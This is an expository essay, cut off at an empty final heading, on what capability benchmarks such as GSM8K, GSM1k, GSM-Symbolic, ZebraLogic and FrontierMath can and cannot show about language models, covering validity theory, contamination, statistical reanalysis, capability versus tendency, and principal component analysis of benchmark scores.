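# What capability benchmarks can and cannot tell us about a language model's behaviour

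## What is a capability benchmark, and when is it valid?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system can do. Many of the best-known benchmarks test language models, which are programs that produce text using a very large neural network trained to predict the next word of a passage. Companies usually release a new model with its scores on benchmarks of mathematics, logic, knowledge and computer code. Customers choose between models partly on those scores, and officials and journalists use them to judge how far the technology has come.

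Benchmarks are older than language models. By the late 1980s DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, had paid for many ambitious projects in translation and object recognition that fell far short of their promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the agency then turned to narrower problems. It released data for building systems and scored those systems on data their builders had not seen. MNIST, a later benchmark in this tradition, consists of small images of handwritten digits. The best programs now identify about 99.87% of them, and researchers regard the problem as solved, though nobody concludes that the programs can read.

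Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. For example, they say that a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems has mathematical reasoning. People want to know whether the model can do mathematics because they would like it to file taxes or teach children, and few care about the problem set itself.

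### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, is a useful example. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They hired people to write the problems from scratch, then split them into 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one.

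Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide the benchmark into a construct (they say "phenomenon"), a task and a metric. The construct is the quality the test is meant to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer school word problems in a few words or figures. The metric is exact match, meaning an answer counts as right if it is the same as the one in the key. A problem with any of these parts can undermine the claim that someone draws from the score.

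Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a test of one depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague background idea to a test without spelling out the idea. Cobbe and colleagues were more explicit about GSM8K, writing that its difficulty lies both in interpreting the question and in reasoning through the steps. But these are two skills, and we can't tell from a single score which of them a weak model lacks.

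The task includes the conditions under which the model works, which can change the score a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic mistakes were hiding the reasoning they wanted to study. They also trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to give the final answer without intermediate steps. Its score on the same problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

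Exact match is quick and objective, but it ignores the working, so a model can get the mark with faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. It can also penalise a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. In one of the three sample problems printed in their paper, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, so they drink 22 and 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a scorer using this key would mark 14 as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors, which is low for a dataset of this kind, but it matters when two strong models differ by a single point.

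Other benchmarks have worse problems with their metric. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, call for a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues dropped bAbI and three similar benchmarks from their analysis. GSM8K passed the same check because it ranked three models in the same order as an earlier large study that used different prompts.

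What, then, does a score support? Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the most modest inference formally. For a model *f* and *n* test problems with questions *xᵢ* and correct answers *yᵢ*, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 if the model's answer matches the key and 1 if it does not. The GSM8K score is simply 1 − R̂(f). The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over all the problems that the writers might have produced in the same way. The measured error is a good estimate of it if the test problems are independent of the model (a model that has memorised them fails this condition), if they are independent draws from one population of problems, and if there are enough of them. With 1,000 problems and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A reader should therefore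 allow roughly 2.5 points either way.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization, and most people who quote a score want to go further. They extrapolate from GSM8K to other kinds of mathematics problem, or they conceptualise, inferring "reasoning" from the problems solved. Each of these inferences needs its own assumptions, which more test problems from the same source cannot justify.

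### Capability and tendency

Better mathematics tests would also not measure a model's tendencies, meaning what it is inclined to do when several responses are open to it. Suppose a pupil shows a chatbot a worked solution with a mistake in the third line, and adds that it took all evening and she is very proud of it. The chatbot needs capability to find the mistake, but whether it points the mistake out or just congratulates her depends on its tendencies. Two models with the same GSM8K score may respond to her quite differently.

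Researchers often call tendencies "propensities". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do, and *PropensityBench* (2025) describes propensities as what models would do if someone gave them dangerous tools. Tendencies also have to be measured differently. In the standard statistical model of a test, each question has a difficulty, and more ability always improves the chance of success, but more of a tendency such as caution helps only up to a point. The battery therefore gives each item a lower and an upper bound on the tendency, and uses a model's responses to estimate where it falls on the scale.

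Tendencies can affect performance on ordinary tasks too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance.

Capability and behaviour are not fully separate, because a capability score also records behaviour. A model that can solve a problem but usually takes a wrong approach will usually look incapable if it gets only one attempt. Cobbe and colleagues allowed for this by also counting the problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model cannot do something, since it may be able to do it but rarely do so.

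### Four kinds of evidence

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. Psychologists have worked on the idea since the 1950s and sort the evidence into several kinds. Four of these matter most for language models.

Content validity concerns the choice of questions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe defining the full set of relevant questions and then sampling from it systematically. Benchmark builders often use whatever questions are readily available instead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is poor evidence of how well a language model does arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for such models.

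To test a benchmark's predictive validity, an investigator gives the test and later compares the scores with an outcome that matters in its own right. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of an office that chooses a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. This choice assumes that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better, and someone has to check the completed forms to find out whether they do.

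Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same thing. If GSM8K and a second mathematics benchmark both measure mathematical reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). Desai and colleagues computed it for every pair among the 48 benchmarks they kept. Benchmarks of the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. "Bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly built.

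Discriminant validity is the counterpart requirement that tests of different things should agree less. The capability benchmarks did poorly here, because tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of reasoning did. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions. They predicted answers they had held back, once assuming that a single ability lay behind both tests and once assuming a separate ability for each, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, less than the 0.016 gain for pairs of reasoning tests. The method can detect a real difference, such as the one between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, where the gain was 0.062. The small gain for reasoning and knowledge does not prove that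 they are the same thing in a language model, because some general ability may raise scores on both, and the analysis did not remove its influence.

A single benchmark can also measure the wrong construct. BBQ is a test of social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15 in average correlation, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is a problem because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

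In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick names two ways a test can miss its construct. Underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct causes differences in scores. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge are a common example of the second. Cronbach and Meehl had already described a supposed test of mathematical competence on which many errors came from misreading the question, and GSM8K may have the same problem. Test format can also cause construct-irrelevant variance. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same answer format and scoring method resembled each other more than a shared concept would explain. The estimated effect of format was 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept.

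### Valid for what?

Most theorists of educational measurement would not call a benchmark such as GSM8K valid or invalid in itself. Messick argues that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to a test's scores, and of the actions they base on that meaning, not of the test itself. The professional standards for testing in the United States, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a matter of degree, as Messick (1990) insists in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, and new findings can raise or lower it.

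A company wants a model to check the sums in children's homework, and picks the one with the higher GSM8K score. A school wants a patient and honest tutor, and picks the same model for the same reason. The score gives the company decent grounds for its choice if the homework resembles the test, but it gives the school almost none, because GSM8K doesn't test patience or honesty.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this view into a working method, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to benchmarks. Evaluators state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then limit the inference to what the evidence supports. Bean and colleagues do something similar with GSM8K. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade school mathematics, while noting that memorised questions have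 probably inflated scores over time. They are more doubtful about extending the result to "logical reasoning".

Critics object that this approach makes validity too broad. Messick includes the social consequences of using a test, which they say makes it hard to tell where measurement ends and policy begins. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) offers a far simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. On the causal reading, the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. That is a demanding standard for a language model. Freiesleben points out that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study the insides of models have traced mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but much less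 for anything as broad as reasoning.

Freiesleben prefers an older idea, Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, in which a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. Their example is temperature. People first judged it by touch. They accepted the thermometer because its readings agreed with touch and also fitted a growing set of other regularities, such as stable melting points, and they eventually trusted it more than touch. To treat reasoning the same way, Freiesleben would start with a map from human psychology, in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. It should correlate with good working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task, run many models on all of them, and check whether the correlations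 match the map. This is much easier with language models than with people, who cannot sit hundreds of tests.

The network view has its own difficulties. If the correlations differ from what the network predicts, either test or the network itself may be wrong, and the data alone cannot show which. The network also describes human minds, and a language model might be organised differently. Borsboom holds that correlations cannot establish what a test measures, however large they are or however well they fit the network.

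I do not think we have to choose between Messick and the network, and neither did Kane, who accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

A claim such as "this model reasons well" needs the network, because the claim means nothing until someone says what reasoning involves. Decisions about homework or tax forms often don't need it, because people can compare the scores with the results of the work itself.

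### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed the field to find out how often benchmark builders attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on the construct, the task, the metric and the claims.

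Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks. Exact match was the most common metric, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part.

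Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a two-point gap between models is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, but the reviewers set a low bar and counted even a paper's own argument that its design captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, which is the minimum needed to check convergent validity.

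These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. A second reviewer checked a random 46 of the papers, and the average agreement was a modest kappa of 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That average covers 30 questions, and reviewers probably disagreed more over whether a definition is contested than over whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference. Still, the shortage of statistical testing is so large that the finding would hold even with considerable reviewer error.

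### The stages of training

A language model's capabilities and tendencies both come from its training, which typically has several stages. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example responses, as Cobbe and colleagues did with the worked solutions in GSM8K. In preference training, they use judgements of which of two responses is better to make the preferred kind more likely, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they have the model try many problems and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a test that runs the model's code.

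## What do high scores in mathematics and logic show?

Mathematics became a standard test of reasoning partly because it is easy to mark. A school word problem states everything the solver needs and has one correct answer, so a program can mark it by exact match. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) points out that researchers can also reword such a problem without starting a dispute about the answer. If the score then falls, the model was relying on the wording. Logic puzzles share these properties. Developers also value both kinds of problem as a source of verifiable rewards for training.

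Automatic marking makes mistakes, usually when a model writes a correct answer in an unexpected format. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that its findings barely changed when people extracted such answers by hand for some of the models. It is a more serious problem if a model answers correctly because it recalls the question.

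### Memorised questions

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on its questions. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for this with GSM1k, a new set of problems that they commissioned and kept private.

To build GSM1k, a team showed hired writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones with the same number of steps. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205. The new problems closely resembled the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when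 guessing would give 20%. People also solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1), so a lower score on GSM1k is unlikely to mean that its questions are harder.

The largest drop was 8.0 percentage points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues saw weaker signs of the same pattern in Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama. Scores for the frontier models, the most capable of their time, changed little. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 92.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.7% to 89.2%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. Chance can produce a difference of about three points on tests of this size.

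The drop for any one model is a rough measure, because it also depends on the prompt. With different worked examples in front of the questions, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and a DeepSeek mathematics model went from doing 3.1 points better on GSM1k to doing 6.4 points worse. The pattern across model families changed less.

To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, the team measured how readily each model would produce the GSM8K test questions. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, given what came before, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it saw in training. For a question made of pieces *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, with *c* characters in all, the measure is

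(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 (p = 0.03). There were exceptions. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability but their scores hardly dropped, while Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite giving it a fairly low probability. Math-Shepherd's developers had trained it with a reward model built from synthetic solutions, which may have passed on GSM8K's solution methods without the questions themselves. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by collecting training data that resembles it, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

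A model that had memorised some problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k, whose problems it could not have seen, but still solved half of them. Frontier models may have scored about as well on the new problems because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

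### New numbers, new words

A model might also be able to solve a kind of question only when it looks familiar. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (October 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers a program could change. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models. In further sets, they made the questions longer by adding one or two conditions, or added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

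In one question of this last kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
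|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine formal reasoning. Their best evidence is that even the strongest models scored much lower when questions included irrelevant clauses. The evidence from new names and numbers is much weaker. For instance, Phi-3.5-mini's score varied by about 15 points between the best and worst of the 50 sets, which they treat as a sign of fragility. But each set has only 100 questions, so a model with an independent 82% chance of answering each one correctly would show a gap of roughly 17 points by luck.

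Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the basic comparison on 20 of the models, all open-weight (anyone can download them) and fairly small. The 50 versions of one question are not independent evidence, because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. They therefore used a model in which each original question *q* has its own difficulty *u_q*:

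log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u_q

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, so β₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. This effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Długosz and colleagues therefore added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that each extra digit adds about one, and included the total in the equation. The effect was then no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, it also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Phi-2 probably set up the calculations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes.

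A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a test with 100 original questions can miss a fall of several points. But the evidence does not support the claim that models in general failed when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their drops would not be significant under a different test that other researchers prefer. The reanalysis did not cover the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, so that 2024 result still stands.

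Somewhat newer models handle distractions much better. Golsefid tested four models on the same 100 questions after making changes that included adding irrelevant sentences. With the heaviest changes given the most weight in the scores, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly 97% and 95%, about the same as on the original questions. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. The added sentences differ from those in GSM-Symbolic, so these figures cannot replace those in the table, but they suggest that distraction was a weakness of particular models rather than a permanent limit.

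Other recent variants keep the numbers and change the story. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite the questions, for example by changing a spreading plague to a spreading rumour, and had people check every result. They tested 14 models or model settings, including GPT-5.1. The average score fell by 2.3 points across all 685 rewritten questions. The paper's main table gives a larger average fall of 4.0 points, and with the strictest filter the fall reaches 12.0, but this is largely a selection effect. The filter removes many of the questions that three other models all answered correctly. This leaves questions that models tend to fail, which are then compared with original questions that were not filtered this way.

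Even the 2.3 points probably overstate the effect of wording, because some rewrites are harder. In one version a shopper spends all but $11 of $1,100. In another she ends up with 1% of her money, which adds a step. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, Singh and colleagues found some direct signs of memorisation, because models sometimes gave the old answer when a rewrite had changed the correct one. They discarded one such rewrite because it had accidentally changed the share of water in a drink, which lowered the correct answer from 14 litres to 13.4.

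Rewriting test questions can also raise scores. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method for generating new versions of test questions and applies it once to each of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the original questions and 98.6% on the new versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.1% and 98.6%. The number of questions that both models missed fell from 28 to 10. Many of those 28 were probably badly written or had a wrong answer in the key. The 28 make up about 2% of the set, close to the error rate that Cobbe and colleagues estimated when they released it.

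The variants have their own errors. Singh and colleagues found a GSM-Symbolic question in which Andre catches six cod but the text gives the weights of only three. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for suspect questions by ranking six models from weak to strong and flagging any question on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would readily explain. They flagged 3.8% of the GSM8K questions they analysed when all six models came from one family, and 28.1% with a mixture of families. Because the result depends so much on which models are compared, a flag is a reason to reread a question, not proof that it is faulty. With leading models scoring 97% or more, a benchmark like this is saturated, meaning that the differences between their scores now depend heavily on chance and on faults in the test.

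### A test of deduction

Logic benchmarks are meant to measure reasoning with little or no arithmetic. ZebraLogic, which Lin, Le Bras and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, consists of 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses. The residents differ in name, drink, pet and so on, and the solver has to work out who has what.

A small puzzle of this type has three houses, three residents (Ann, Bill and Cara) and three drinks (tea, milk and coffee). Ann lives directly to the left of the coffee drinker, Cara lives in the third house, and Bill drinks tea. If Ann lived in the first house, Bill would live in the second and drink coffee, which contradicts the last clue. So Ann lives in the second house and Cara drinks coffee. That leaves the first house for Bill and the milk for Ann.

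To build a puzzle, a program chooses a random arrangement and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues as long as the remaining ones still allow only one solution. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements. The example above has 36, and the largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Researchers can easily control the difficulty and can generate new puzzles whenever they suspect that models have memorised the old ones.

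Solving a ZebraLogic puzzle takes more than deduction, because a model gets credit only if the whole grid is right and so must keep track of dozens of facts through long working without a slip. It can also use trial and error, proposing an arrangement and checking it against the clues, as a simple computer program would. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer therefore have a large advantage. In the original study, OpenAI's o1, which does this, solved 81% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o solved about a third. Both did much worse on the largest grids. By July 2025 Alibaba was reporting about 95% for a version of its open-weight model Qwen3, so ZebraLogic can now do little to distinguish strong models from one another.

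It also leaves out much of what people mean by logical thinking. Every clue is true and necessary, and each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a solver never has to doubt a premise, ignore irrelevant information or conclude that the clues don't determine an answer.

### Right answers and right arguments

ZebraLogic, like GSM8K, gives marks only for the final answer. Suppose a test asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. A model might notice that the first few sums are 1, 4 and 9, guess that the sum of the first *n* is *n*², and answer 10,000. It would get full marks without having proved the formula. Guessing from the first few cases would give the wrong answer if the question were whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. It is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

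In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest, before the solutions could enter any model's training data. The problems require full proofs, and expert human judges marked each attempt as they would a contestant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%, although leading models at the time did very well in contests that require only a numerical answer. The models often failed by skipping the hard step or generalising from a few small cases, and they nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. When the researchers used language models to do the marking, the scores were up to twenty times too high.

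That result is now out of date. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires written proofs. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 contest, as the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

Models have also reached very high scores on harder benchmarks. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems by professional mathematicians, with the hardest in Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it opened in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that month and solved the last problem that no earlier model had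 solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath also marks answers automatically, so this score alone would leave some doubt about whether the model's arguments were sound.

The research results of 2026 remove most of that doubt. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A lucky guess or a missing step fails the check. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but that takes far less work than checking the proof themselves.

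In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The Unique Games proof and both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions in Lean.

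Memorisation cannot explain these results, because there was no known solution to memorise, and neither familiar wording nor a lenient marker can explain them. The 2024 studies correctly found that some models' scores were inflated, but the broader conclusion that language models cannot reason mathematically no longer holds. However, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, so the result shows what a large, organised system can do, and a customer should not expect the same from a single reply.

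### Questions the tests leave out

The mathematical ability is real, then, but the tests don't show how a model does on anything they don't sample. Nearly all of these problems are carefully stated and have an answer that a solver is supposed to find, which is often not true of people's own questions.

Golsefid also changed the 100 school problems so that they had no valid answer, and counted how often each model refused or pointed out the fault. When essential information was missing, all four models did so more than 90% of the time. When the premise was impossible (for instance, a shop sells 20 of its 12 loaves), o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected in only 7% to 8% of cases, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, objected in 47% of cases, though it was the weakest of the four on the ordinary problems.

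The instructions asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, and another language model judged the responses with no human check. But the models still objected under the same instructions when information was missing. A model that can subtract 20 from 12 is presumably capable of seeing that a shop cannot have minus eight loaves. Whether it mentions this is a tendency, which a GSM8K score does not measure because GSM8K has no questions of this kind.

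The scores also do not show whether mathematical skill carries over to other work, and a single average does not show whether a model would solve the same problem a second time. A bookkeeper who gives a model accounts containing an impossible figure needs to know all of this, and would have to test the model on accounts to find out.

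## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other tasks?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. Language models show it too, so a good mathematics score is some evidence that a model will do well on other tasks. But comparing scores across many models can show only that skills go together, not that learning mathematics improves the others. A model may be good at both mathematics and code because its developer worked on both, in which case more training in mathematics might do nothing for its code. To find out whether it does, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and test it on code.

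### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI, the group that runs FrontierMath, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found slightly closer agreement on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively.

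These figures depend heavily on which models are in the sample. One benchmark in Epoch's collection has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks can easily disagree over so narrow a range. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. A customer choosing between three current models should therefore expect agreement below 0.73.

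### Principal component analysis

Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis, which replaces a large set of test scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. Here is an invented example with four models and three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
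| A | 20 | 20 | 30 | −2.37 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0 | −0.63 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 70 | 2.37 | 0 |

The analyst first puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D's scores become 1.34, 1.34 and 1.41. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3.

The next step is to find the weights *w* for which the weighted sum of the rescaled scores *z*,

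w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃,

varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. In this example the best weights are 0.57 for maths, 0.57 for coding and 0.60 for science. Model D's value is 0.57 × 1.34 + 0.57 × 1.34 + 0.60 × 1.41 = 2.37. The sum has a variance of 2.8 across the four models, so this first component holds 2.8/3, or 93%, of the total.

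The analyst then looks for a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Its weights are 0.71 for maths, −0.71 for coding and 0 for science, and it accounts for the other 7% of the variation. B and C tie on the first component, but the second shows that C is better than B at maths and worse at coding.

The first component looks like a measure of general capability because all its weights are positive. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this analysis on twelve capability benchmarks. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have only been through pre-training. It accounted for 79.4% in Zhu's data and about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

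A figure like 71% is largely another way of stating the correlations. If every pair among *b* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first component would hold a share of

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b.

The average correlation between tests in the chat-model data was 0.675. For twelve tests, that gives a share of 70%, almost exactly what the analysis found. If the tests were unrelated, the share would be about 8%.

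The share of the variance that a single component explains also depends on the choice of tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks of the kind psychologists use with people, the first component explained only 39%. Strong models can also do badly on a simple task that standard benchmarks leave out. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models, then tested several leading models on a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. On the easy version with pictures, eleven people averaged about 0.96 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00.

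### A single capability score

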